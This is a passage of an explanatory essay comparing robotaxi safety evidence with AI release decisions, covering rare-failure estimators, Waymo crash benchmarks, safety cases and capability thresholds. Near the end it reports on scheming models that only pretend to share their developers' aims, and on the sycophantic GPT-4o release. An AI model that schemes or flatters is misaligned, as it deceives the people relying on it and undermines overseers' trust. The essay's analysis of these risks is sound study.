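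Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also propose an estimator that breaks a rare event into more likely steps. For example, six steps that each succeed one time in ten give a probability of one in a million. The estimator moves through the model's activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and starts the next step from them.

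When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, this estimator did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. When the loss penalized underestimates much more heavily, the decomposition did best because it tends to overestimate. A developer should therefore decide how bad an underestimate would be before comparing methods. For a catastrophic failure, an estimator that overestimates is preferable, although one that always does so will eventually block a safe release. The new estimator samples from a fitted approximation of the model's activations, and it made some large underestimates where the fit was poor.

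### From a small test to a large deployment

A developer also needs to know what failures to expect as the number of users grows. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this from near misses in a small test. For each query, they measure the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model misbehaves if it answers that query once. A query that gets a safe answer in the test may still have an elicitation probability of 1%, so these probabilities provide more information than the pass rate alone.

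They found that the highest elicitation probability grows predictably with the number of queries. The negative logarithm of that probability falls by a roughly constant factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. With invented numbers, a forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | Negative log of the highest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 8 | 0.03% |
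| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten riskiest queries in a test of 100 to 1,000 queries, then forecast how risky the worst query would be among up to 90,000. They tested several Claude models with queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the transformed scores. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

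In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled complete answers and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether at least one query would succeed more than half the time were correct in three quarters of cases. They couldn't check forecasts for billions of queries, because measuring the true answer at that scale is impractical. They also extrapolated a long way from only ten data points, and the result depends on which queries are in the test.

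### Where the probabilities come from

Every method that estimates a failure rate needs a distribution of situations, and in driving, developers can measure much of it. They can record how often other cars cut in, how closely and at what speed. The rare end of the distribution is less certain, because recordings contain few emergencies and developers have to extrapolate to them. Traffic also differs between cities, but other drivers don't normally look for manoeuvres that will make a robotaxi crash.

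Part of the calculation is easier for a language model than for a car. A developer can use the model to compute the exact probability of any reply to a given prompt, whereas a car developer has to estimate how likely a pedestrian is to step into the road. But the language model developer still doesn't know which prompts people will send. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they leave attackers who adapt to the model for later work.

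An opponent can make that assumption badly wrong. Suppose a model fails on one prompt in a billion and receives 100 million prompts a day. Ordinary use would produce a failure about once every ten days. If someone finds a prompt that causes the failure and 10,000 people copy it the next day, that day's failure rate is about one in 10,000. This is 100,000 times the estimate, though the estimate may still have been accurate for the earlier prompts. Against determined opponents, whether a failure exists and how hard it is to find matter more than how often it occurs in normal use.

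Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give every possible prompt some probability, then estimating whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. This would cover prompts that an opponent might choose, but it requires far more sensitive estimators. If the roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token prompts are equally likely and only one causes a catastrophe, the estimator has to distinguish a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰ from zero. Researchers have so far checked these estimators against known answers only down to about 10⁻⁹.

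## What road miles can and cannot prove

On public roads, a car meets each situation as often as it occurs in real traffic, so developers don't have to guess how common each one is. They can calculate a crash rate by dividing crashes by miles. But the worst crashes are so rare that the count can stay at zero for a very long time, and a count of zero is compatible with a wide range of crash rates.

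### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a death. If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of λ per mile, the chance of such a clean record is e^(−λn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives λn ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/n. A million miles without a death show only that the death rate is below three per million miles, a limit about 275 times the human rate.

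Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), asked how far a fleet would have to drive to match human drivers by this test. Americans had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so

n = 3 / (1.09 / 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

To show that it is at least as safe as human drivers, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would be expected to have three deaths in that distance, and has only a 5% chance of having none. A fleet with 90% fewer deaths would pass about three times in four. A single death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that it is safer. Reported injuries are about 70 times as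 common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one are enough to show that a fleet at least matches the human injury rate.

"Driving to Safety," a 2016 RAND paper, concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before release, and this has held up. The paper estimated that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, but it accumulated those miles by running a taxi service.

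### Waymo's record

Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 55 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 357 |
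| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 841 |

The top row implies about 3 serious crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Even the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, about nine crashes, would be 85% below the benchmark. The category depends on police reports, and Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't get one, so a few missing reports could matter with so small a total.

The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. A careful car can avoid most conflicts at intersections but has less control over the driver behind it.

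*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) summarises two of the peer-reviewed studies in which Waymo's researchers developed these methods. In the earlier study, covering 7.1 million miles, Waymo's cars had 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers. The later study, covering 56.7 million miles, found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead. Over 25 million miles, it found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall and 90% fewer than for drivers of recent car models.

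The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the companies' descriptions of incidents from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They found 64 such crashes in 50 million driverless Waymo miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06, even though they counted every uncertain case as reportable. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but it had driven little there.

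### Building the human benchmark

To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo starts with police reports and mileage from the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and vehicles other than passenger cars. It counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a two-car crash in the human data involves two human drivers, while one in Waymo's data usually involves only one Waymo. It then gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

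Suppose human drivers in a county have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown. Their average is three. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a rate of five, the rate human drivers would have with that mix. If the fleet has two crashes per million miles, its rate is 33% below the county average but 60% below the rate for people driving in the same places. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, reports that after one company's commercial launch in San Francisco, the benchmark for the streets its cars used was over 30% above the county's.

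Waymo also raises the injury benchmark to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%.

In San Francisco, estimates of Waymo's safety vary widely with these choices. Waymo uses a benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and reports a 90% reduction. Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, which isn't corrected for underreporting and covers the whole urban area, including quieter suburbs. Comparing Waymo's own crash rate with that lower benchmark would give a 47% reduction, but this is unfair to Waymo because its count includes minor injuries that human drivers wouldn't report. Teoh and colleagues' own count leaves out most of those injuries and gives 76%. All three comparisons favor Waymo, but the size of its advantage is much less certain than the confidence intervals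 suggest.

### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven far enough, but others have tried to make one. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who divided the 127 million miles Waymo had driven at the time by the two fatal crashes its cars had been in. The result, one fatal crash per 64 million miles, looks worse than the American average of one death per 80 million.

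The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* argues that the two figures measure different things. Many fatal crashes involve several vehicles. The American average divides deaths by the miles of all vehicles, whereas Raifman's figure counts each crash entirely against Waymo. If crashes are counted per vehicle, human drivers are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, and Waymo does slightly better. The safety engineer Phil Koopman prefers to divide each death among the vehicles involved, which gives Waymo 0.47 deaths. In one of the Waymo crashes, a speeding driver hit a line of cars waiting at a light. In the other, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo and another car then killed the rider.

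The Argument is right about the units, but two crashes are too few to settle the matter, because they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from one per 18 million miles to one per 520 million. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles. Waymo drove about 100 million in the first half of 2026, so at that pace it would take more than eight years to reach 2 billion.

Until then, researchers have to use injuries and airbag deployments as proxies for deaths. This is reasonable if robotaxi crashes turn fatal about as often as human crashes of the same severity. They might be deadlier, for example, if robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts, as Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper. Teoh and colleagues found at least one unbelted person in 5 of the 33 occupied Waymo cars in their sample. Still, robotaxi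 injury crashes would have to be several times as deadly as human ones to cancel out an 82% reduction.

### The critics and the replies

Some critics think the average driver is too easy to beat. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so beating it doesn't make a car safe. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. It compares its cars with an attentive reference driver only in simulated scenarios. The average is the right benchmark for judging whether robotaxis reduce harm, but a poor one for judging whether a particular crash was acceptable.

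Self-driving cars could also be compared with professional drivers. An organisation called Impact NYC reported that Waymo has a higher rate of serious or fatal crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, but Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, rejects that finding. Waymo puts its own rate at about 1.1 per 100 million miles, slightly below the national rate for deaths alone. For the finding to hold, the for-hire fleet's rate would have to be even lower, so the report probably counts serious crashes differently.

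Liu told Zipper that he hadn't seen an unbiased analysis and that researchers lacked the raw data. The claim about raw data is hard to defend, since federal rules require companies to report crashes and anyone can download Waymo's reports. The IIHS study has since answered much of the complaint about bias. But the mileage still comes from Waymo, which volunteers it, and other operators publish too little for anyone to calculate their crash rates. The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to identify from these descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7.

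Empty cars reduce injuries without making the driving any safer. Jang found that nobody was aboard the driverless car in about half of driverless crashes. Among crashes above a severity threshold, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% for human-driven cars, and empty cars accounted for about 42% of that gap. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, though empty cars could still have a smaller effect on the injury figures.

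Waymo also drives on slower roads. In the IIHS data, 48% of its crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The Argument replies that busy city streets have more crashes per mile than the national average. Both points can be true, because slow streets may have many crashes but fewer deadly ones. Neither Waymo's comparison nor the IIHS study includes freeways, so this record is no evidence that the cars are safe there. It is also no evidence that they are safe in snow.

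### Old miles and new software

The 271 million miles come from many versions of the software. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because an update could make the cars much more dangerous overnight. Waymo says that splitting the miles by version would leave too few per version for a statistical comparison, and that it evaluates every release separately before using it.

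After a full reset of the mileage count, the whole fleet, driving about 4 million miles a week, would need three and a half weeks without a serious crash before the zero-failure bound fell below the human rate of 0.21 per million miles. For deaths, it would need more than a year, and Waymo would probably have changed the software again by then.

Old miles remain partly relevant. They show how other people behave around the cars, how well the sensors last, and how the remote staff cope. They are also evidence about the company's process for approving releases. If a company has made 50 major updates and none proved dangerous, the same bound puts the chance that any one update is dangerous at no more than about 6%. That assumes the next update is like the earlier ones, which is doubtful if it replaces the whole driving network.

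A fault can also be completely absent from the crash record. Waymo's school bus violations, for example, had led to no known collisions by the time of the recall, so they would not have shown up in the injury statistics.

### Tempe and the safety driver

Test miles with a safety driver measure the software and the driver together. Suppose safety drivers catch 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise cause a crash. Three million miles without a crash would then put the upper limit on the crash rate at one per million miles for the car and driver together, but 100 per million for the software alone. If the drivers' attention slips and they catch only 90 of every 100 errors, crashes become ten times as frequent with no change in the software.

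In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, with a safety driver at the wheel. The NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path, and that the driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. The safety driver was therefore the main protection against the errors the test was meant to find.

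Better software can make this problem worse, because a person who hasn't had to intervene for weeks has little reason to keep watching. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the same fatigue among people who supervise driver assistance. A developer therefore needs to measure its safety drivers' attention as well as the car's mistakes.

### A billion messages

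Futurism's *Wreck Less* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies self-driving cars, joking about the passengers that "if Waymo worked as well as ChatGPT, they'd be dead". A chatbot's mistakes rarely kill anyone immediately, so the harm they cause is much harder to count.

| | A billion miles | A billion messages |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed | About five years, at Waymo's pace in early 2026 | Under ten days, for a service with 100 million conversations a day |
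| What an analyst can count | About 12 deaths at the US rate for 2024; 3,770 injury crashes at Waymo's benchmark | About 3.2 million replies with fabricated facts, at the rate OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4 |
| Outside records of harm | Police reports, insurance claims, death certificates | Occasional complaints, lawsuits and news stories |
| Human rate | Known, with some dispute about adjustments | Unknown for most harms |

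With a billion miles, an analyst could draw a conclusion even about deaths. If a fleet had six or fewer deaths where human drivers would have 12, the analyst could call it safer than average at the usual 95% confidence level. The billion messages give a far more precise rate for fabricated facts, but the analyst can't tell how many of the 3.2 million fabrications hurt anyone. Most were probably harmless, and a few may have led someone to take the wrong dose of a drug.

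The zero-failure bound is also weaker when harms go unseen. If the company would learn of only a share d of the harms, n messages without a known case give a bound of about 3/(dn). For a billion messages and a d of 1%, that is 300 harms per billion messages, 100 times the bound for a harm the company would always learn of. Nobody knows d for most harms, so the bound often can't be calculated.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about mixing two medicines, gets a wrong answer and falls ill the next day. The company has a record of the conversation but not of the illness, and the hospital may never learn that the user asked a chatbot. Even someone with both records would have to work out whether the user would have taken the medicines anyway. If a chatbot encourages a delusion over several months, users or months of use are a better unit of exposure than single messages.

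Public incident databases don't solve this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) divides reported incidents with automated vehicles by the miles companies drove in California, and gets 1.67 per million miles. The human rate is about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, but the two are hard to compare because, as the paper warns, its incidents come from many places and include near misses. A similar calculation for chatbots would have the same problem, and an outsider usually wouldn't know how many messages to divide by.

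A developer could itself build part of the missing human benchmark. It could give the same 10,000 medical questions to pharmacists and to the model, then have doctors grade the answers without knowing who wrote them. This would compare errors but not injuries, and the pharmacists might take more care than usual because they were in a study. The comparison is easier for an agent that edits a company's records, because the company can check how often its own staff delete the wrong file.

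## The decision to release and the safety case

At the end of testing, a new version of the driving software has a predicted collision rate, scores from scenario tests, a list of unresolved bugs and the road record of earlier versions. These results have different units and can conflict, so somebody has to decide whether together they justify a release. Favarò and colleagues at Waymo describe the twelve criteria and three levels of responsibility that the company uses to make this decision. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the criteria before releasing safety-relevant software updates, moving into new areas or introducing new vehicles.

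### Waymo's twelve criteria

| Criterion | What the reviewers look at |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and met the safety requirements that followed |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit each known weakness, and how much harm would result |
| Verification and validation | The risk from requirements that haven't passed their tests |
| Collision avoidance testing | Results against a reference driver in conflicts that other people start |
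| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and cars that staff have to retrieve |
| Rules of the road | Scenario scores, and success rates for the most important traffic laws |
| Vulnerable road users | Notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, from all the other criteria |
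| High severity | Performance in scenarios likely to injure someone badly, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | Each reported bug, rated by its worst plausible outcome |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the more serious risks on time |
| Field safety | What monitoring of the cars on the road finds, and how well that monitoring works |

Four of the criteria (system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety) are largely about the company's own work. A version that drives well could still fail one of them if, for example, the company hasn't finished the hazard analysis for a new sensor.

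Waymo sets a target for each criterion before an evaluation begins. Each method has an owner, an expert who runs it and recommends the target. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the recommendations, and a Safety Board approves them. After the evaluation, each owner writes and presents a report on the release candidate, the committee drafts a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides.

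Favarò and colleagues give no target values in their paper. They argue that the industry and its regulators first have to agree on which measurements to use. Fixing the targets early makes it harder for managers to excuse a bad result, but outsiders can't tell whether the targets are strict.

No formula combines the twelve results. A weakness in the car's network connection and a rate of minor collisions have no common unit, and Favarò and colleagues think a single risk total can't be achieved at present. No criterion formally outranks the others, and one missed target rarely determines the release decision. But single events have blocked entire releases and restricted fleets already on the road.

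The Safety Board decides whether to release a candidate and how widely. If a candidate is expected to have fewer collisions than the version it replaces but stops in traffic more often than its target allows, the board can reject it, or approve it for fewer miles or fewer cities while engineers work on the stops.

Judgment is useful because a score can be misleading. In Waymo's 2022 collision tests, more cautious braking made one score worse. But judgment also lets a committee explain away a result it doesn't like, and all three levels of responsibility are inside the company. The paper doesn't specify whether the chief executive can overrule the Safety Board.

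The August 2025 software that drove past stopped school buses presumably went through this review. Compliance with traffic laws is one of the twelve criteria, but it isn't publicly known whether there was a separate target for stopped school buses. If the target had been to handle 99.9% of encounters correctly, the faulty software might have met it.

### What goes into a safety case

Waymo uses a readiness review to assess a particular release, and a safety case to assess whether that review can be trusted. A separate team writes the safety case so that the people who run a test aren't the only ones looking for its flaws. Other developers use "safety case" to mean the whole argument that a system is safe enough. In both uses, a safety case links claims to evidence and explains why the evidence is enough.

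A very small one for the school bus rule might look like this, with invented evidence:

- **Claim:** in Austin, the car poses no unreasonable risk to children getting on or off a school bus.
- **Sub-claim 1:** the car recognises a bus that has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Evidence: tests with seven models of bus in daylight, at dusk and in rain.
- **Sub-claim 2:** having stopped, the car stays still until the signals end. Evidence: 200 track runs with traffic queueing behind it.
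- **Sub-claim 3:** a wrong answer from a remote assistant can't send the car past the bus. Evidence: 500 simulated encounters with deliberately wrong answers.
- **Argument:** the hazard analysis found only three ways for the car to pass a stopped bus, and each sub-claim rules one of them out.
- **Doubt:** after a software update, the car might calculate that it is blocking the bus and move off to make room.

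Safety engineers call such a doubt a defeater. The test results are still true, but this defeater breaks the argument by adding a fourth way to pass the bus. The developer could answer it by adding runs in which the car really is in the way, and by repeating the bus tests after every change to the prediction software. Without the written argument, an engineer looking at 200 successful runs would have less reason to ask what the runs had left out.

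UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020, sets out what the safety case for a driverless vehicle should address. It sets no maximum crash rate and lets developers choose their tests. Its main contribution is long lists of topics to cover, including maintenance, software tools and the behaviour of people around the car, and of common mistakes in safety arguments. Developers generally have to justify leaving out a topic. The standard also calls for an independent assessment and for measurements that show when a claim is no longer true, such as the rate at which cars on the road misclassify buses.

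Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and they spread after accidents in other industries cast doubt on fixed design rules. There is little direct evidence that they prevent accidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), a review of the idea for AI, reports that most practitioners consider them effective, while critics object that they can create false assurance because a good one is hard to write and check. A team that starts from the claim "our car is safe" may also collect the evidence that fits it. Recording doubts helps only if somebody has the time and authority to pursue them.

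### UN Regulation 185

Many governments are about to make the safety case a condition for selling a driverless car. On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle rules voted for two regulations with the same requirements, Regulation 185 under a 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 treaty. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 treaty voted on Regulation 185, and all of them supported it. Countries in that treaty accept each other's approvals, so a car approved in one can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 treaty, which has no such arrangement.

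The regulation relies on three kinds of check:

1. Auditors examine the safety management system, which is the manufacturer's set of procedures and responsibilities for safety from development until after release.
2. Assessors review the safety case. They also judge whether the simulators and test tracks behind it are credible.
3. Assessors can run tests of their own to confirm the manufacturer's results.

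The manufacturer also has to justify its test coverage and report on its cars after release. The standard of safety is a competent and careful human driver. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft companion text, notes that the draft sets no numerical performance requirements. One of the draft's rules, for example, is that the car's driving "shall not cause a collision".

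With so few numbers, a lot depends on the assessors. Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's expertise also apply to countries that accept another authority's approval. Britain's representative replied that they bind only the authority granting it, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A Swiss passenger may therefore depend on the work of an authority that the manufacturer chose. Even if that authority's assessors are easily satisfied, their approval counts in every country that applies the regulation.

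The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and suppliers in the US, supported the vote but had many objections to the draft. It argued that no country has the technical capacity to review safety cases in the depth the draft describes. If that is right, a country could train assessors or drop the review.

Some of the alliance's complaints are about vagueness. Nobody has defined how well a competent and careful driver performs, and the draft doesn't specify how many scenarios are enough, so a manufacturer could face endless testing. The alliance would prefer "absence of unreasonable risk" as the standard until better measurements exist. That standard has no number either, so it would make the obligation more flexible but no clearer.

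The alliance also objects to review before release. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA intervenes afterwards if it finds a problem. The draft had no deadline for assessors and no process for appeals, so a slow review could keep a safer car off the road. The draft also left unclear whether the required independent reviewer could work for the manufacturer, and who would be liable if that reviewer approved a dangerous car.

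A less obvious objection is that lawyers for an injured person could obtain the safety case and use it against the manufacturer. A useful safety case records what its writers are unsure about, but a company has a reason to leave those doubts out if it expects them to be read out in court. The alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. This protection would probably lead companies to write more honest safety cases, but it would also deny injured people some of the best evidence about what the company knew.

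### Legal status in December 2026

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 treaty that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. With 62 parties, 13 objections would stop it. The period ends on 30 January 2027, and the regulation would take effect on the day it is adopted. The process is taking much longer than the month or so that the UN forecast in June.

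The companion regulation isn't binding in itself. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that belongs to the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of it, and has to notify the UN forum if it decides it can't. Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027.

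The details are still changing. On 13 November, the working group submitted a guidance document on how to apply both regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Japan has proposed a review of whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. Because these systems lack separate steps, a sub-claim in the safety case about recognising a bus would be harder to support.

### Safety cases for frontier models

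AI companies and governments became interested in safety cases around 2024. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: the objective, the argument, the evidence and the scope within which the argument holds. They illustrate this with a frontier model that anybody can use through an online account.

The objective in their sketch is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths below one in 10 million per year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks the necessary abilities. Experts choose "red lines", levels of ability that would be dangerous, and evaluations and red-team reports provide evidence that the model is below them. Better prompts and software can make a model more capable after release, so the scope includes a year of such improvements and some further training. Beyond that,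 the developer has to write a new case.

The evidence falls far short of showing that the objective is met. If the developer had only a record of safe operation, the zero-failure bound used for road miles would require about 30 million years without a catastrophe. The red lines are meant to avoid the need for such a record by showing that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. But failing a set of biology tasks doesn't imply any particular probability of catastrophe, and testers may have missed a prompt that would have made the model succeed. Buhl and colleagues offer the sketch only as an illustration and don't claim that it would be sufficient.

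A safety case could still improve on a developer's frontier safety framework. To comply with the framework, the developer only has to show that the model is below a threshold or that the promised safeguards are in place. In a safety case, the developer would also have to explain why a model just below the threshold is safe enough to release. Developers could find this uncomfortable, because many thresholds depend on expert judgment with very little data behind it.

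Bloomfield and Rushby's objection to relying on large learned components applies here too, because a well-organised argument doesn't make the network easier to understand. For a chatbot, their preference for simple guards could mean relying more on account checks and limits on which tools the model can use than on its training to refuse. A filter for questions about weapons helps less, since it usually has to be a learned model too.

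*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), by Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, proposes a broader safety case that is "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG). It covers the whole system in the place where people use it, considers privacy and fairness alongside safety, and treats the hazards of a frontier model as one part of the argument. This suits a hospital that installs a medical assistant, because the hospital can describe its patients, staff and procedures. The developer of a public chatbot knows much less about how and where people will use it, so the safety case has to allow for settings the developer will never see.

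### Has AI safety borrowed only the form?

Safety engineers have made the most direct criticism of existing work. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) contend that AI alignment researchers have borrowed the safety case from industries such as aviation and nuclear power without the discipline that makes it useful there. In those industries, engineers start the case during development and maintain it until the system goes out of service. In much of the alignment work, researchers argue at release that tests haven't revealed anything dangerous.

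They compare this with an aircraft engine. People trust the engine because engineers reduced its hazards at every stage of design, and the bird-strike test is just one part of the argument. A comparable safety case for a frontier model would cover choices about training data and methods, such as whether to remove material on biological weapons. It would also include a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and who is dealing with it, and name a person who accepts the remaining risk.

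In one of their examples, a published template for an AI safety case cites evidence directly for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without arguing why that evidence is enough. A safety case exists to provide that argument. They also question definitions of hazards that count only catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It seems odd to call a model's pursuit of the wrong goal a hazard only once the expected damage passes a threshold. A car developer who logged only fatal hazards would miss many of the minor failures that precede them.

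Feakins and colleagues sketch an alternative for two hazards, models that help with weapons of mass destruction and models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. For each, they call for evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. This structure is better and gives a reviewer more places to find a mistake, but it doesn't produce much stronger evidence. They cite an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo Research used training to reduce scheming from over 10% of tests to under 1%, and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. A rate below 1% in a laboratory test doesn't establish how often a model will scheme in use, or how bad the result could be.

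They also acknowledge a difficulty with multiplying probability by severity. If the worst outcome is the end of humanity, even a tiny probability seems to make the risk unlimited. They propose a British rule that risks must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further safety measures would cost grossly more than they achieve. This works fairly well for a factory, where the people at risk are mostly workers and neighbours. Letting one company decide what is practicable is much less convincing when everybody bears the risk.

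Feakins and colleagues discuss a different worry, raised by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks that asking a company for a safety case can distort its reasoning, and that the company should concentrate on gathering evidence about the risks. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects such evidence throughout development. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since both sides oppose writing a favourable document after the decision has been made. A company under commercial pressure might still write one.

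### Capability thresholds and vetoes

Frontier releases have so far depended mostly on capability thresholds. OpenAI's framework of April 2025, for example, had a "High" threshold in biology for models that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. A model that reached it could be released only with safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, a model needed safeguards during development too.

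Feakins and colleagues compare such levels with the integrity levels used in other industries, such as the car industry's ASILs. In both schemes, a higher level requires stronger precautions. But ASILs come from a shared standard, whereas each AI company writes its own thresholds, based on what the model can do. Better test results also make a car easier to approve, while a model that gets better at biology may need more safeguards before its release.

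Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 shows how this works when the tests are inconclusive. The company hadn't established that the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. It therefore released the model with the stricter safeguards as a precaution. Anthropic was right to require evidence that a model is below the threshold before releasing it without those safeguards. Under Waymo's criteria, it would have needed more evidence, including an estimate of how often the model would cause harm in ordinary use, compared with a benchmark.

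Thresholds also miss harms outside the listed domains. Before OpenAI released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, its standard tests and user trials looked good, but some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. No dangerous-capability threshold was involved, so the framework gave no reason to stop the release. OpenAI afterwards promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence was qualitative and the metrics looked good. This is close to Waymo's approach, in which a single worrying event can outweigh a good average.

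The right to stop a release belongs to different people in each system:

| Release | Who decides inside the company | Which public authority can refuse beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo software | The Safety Board | None at federal level; California can refuse or restrict permits for the service |
| A car under Regulation 185 | The manufacturer | The approval authority to which it applies |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of the safety policy | None in the US |
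| An OpenAI model under the 2025 framework | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group; the board can reverse the decision | None in the US |

At the two AI companies, the people who made the final decision on a release were also responsible for the company's commercial success. OpenAI's safety group could recommend against a release but couldn't prevent one, and to stop one the board would have had to overrule its own chief executive. Waymo's Safety Board is also internal and faces similar pressure, but it has formal authority over both the targets and the release, and California can revoke Waymo's permits if the board's judgment proves poor.

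## Expanding the operating domain in stages

When Waymo's Safety Board approves a release, it also decides where the new software may drive and how much. Favarò and colleagues treat these limits as a way to control risk, because the harm a fault can do depends on how far the faulty software drives. They describe four controls:

1. **Conditions in scope.** The board chooses which new attributes of the operational design domain (ODD) the release may use. If there is little evidence about dense fog, it can leave dense fog out.
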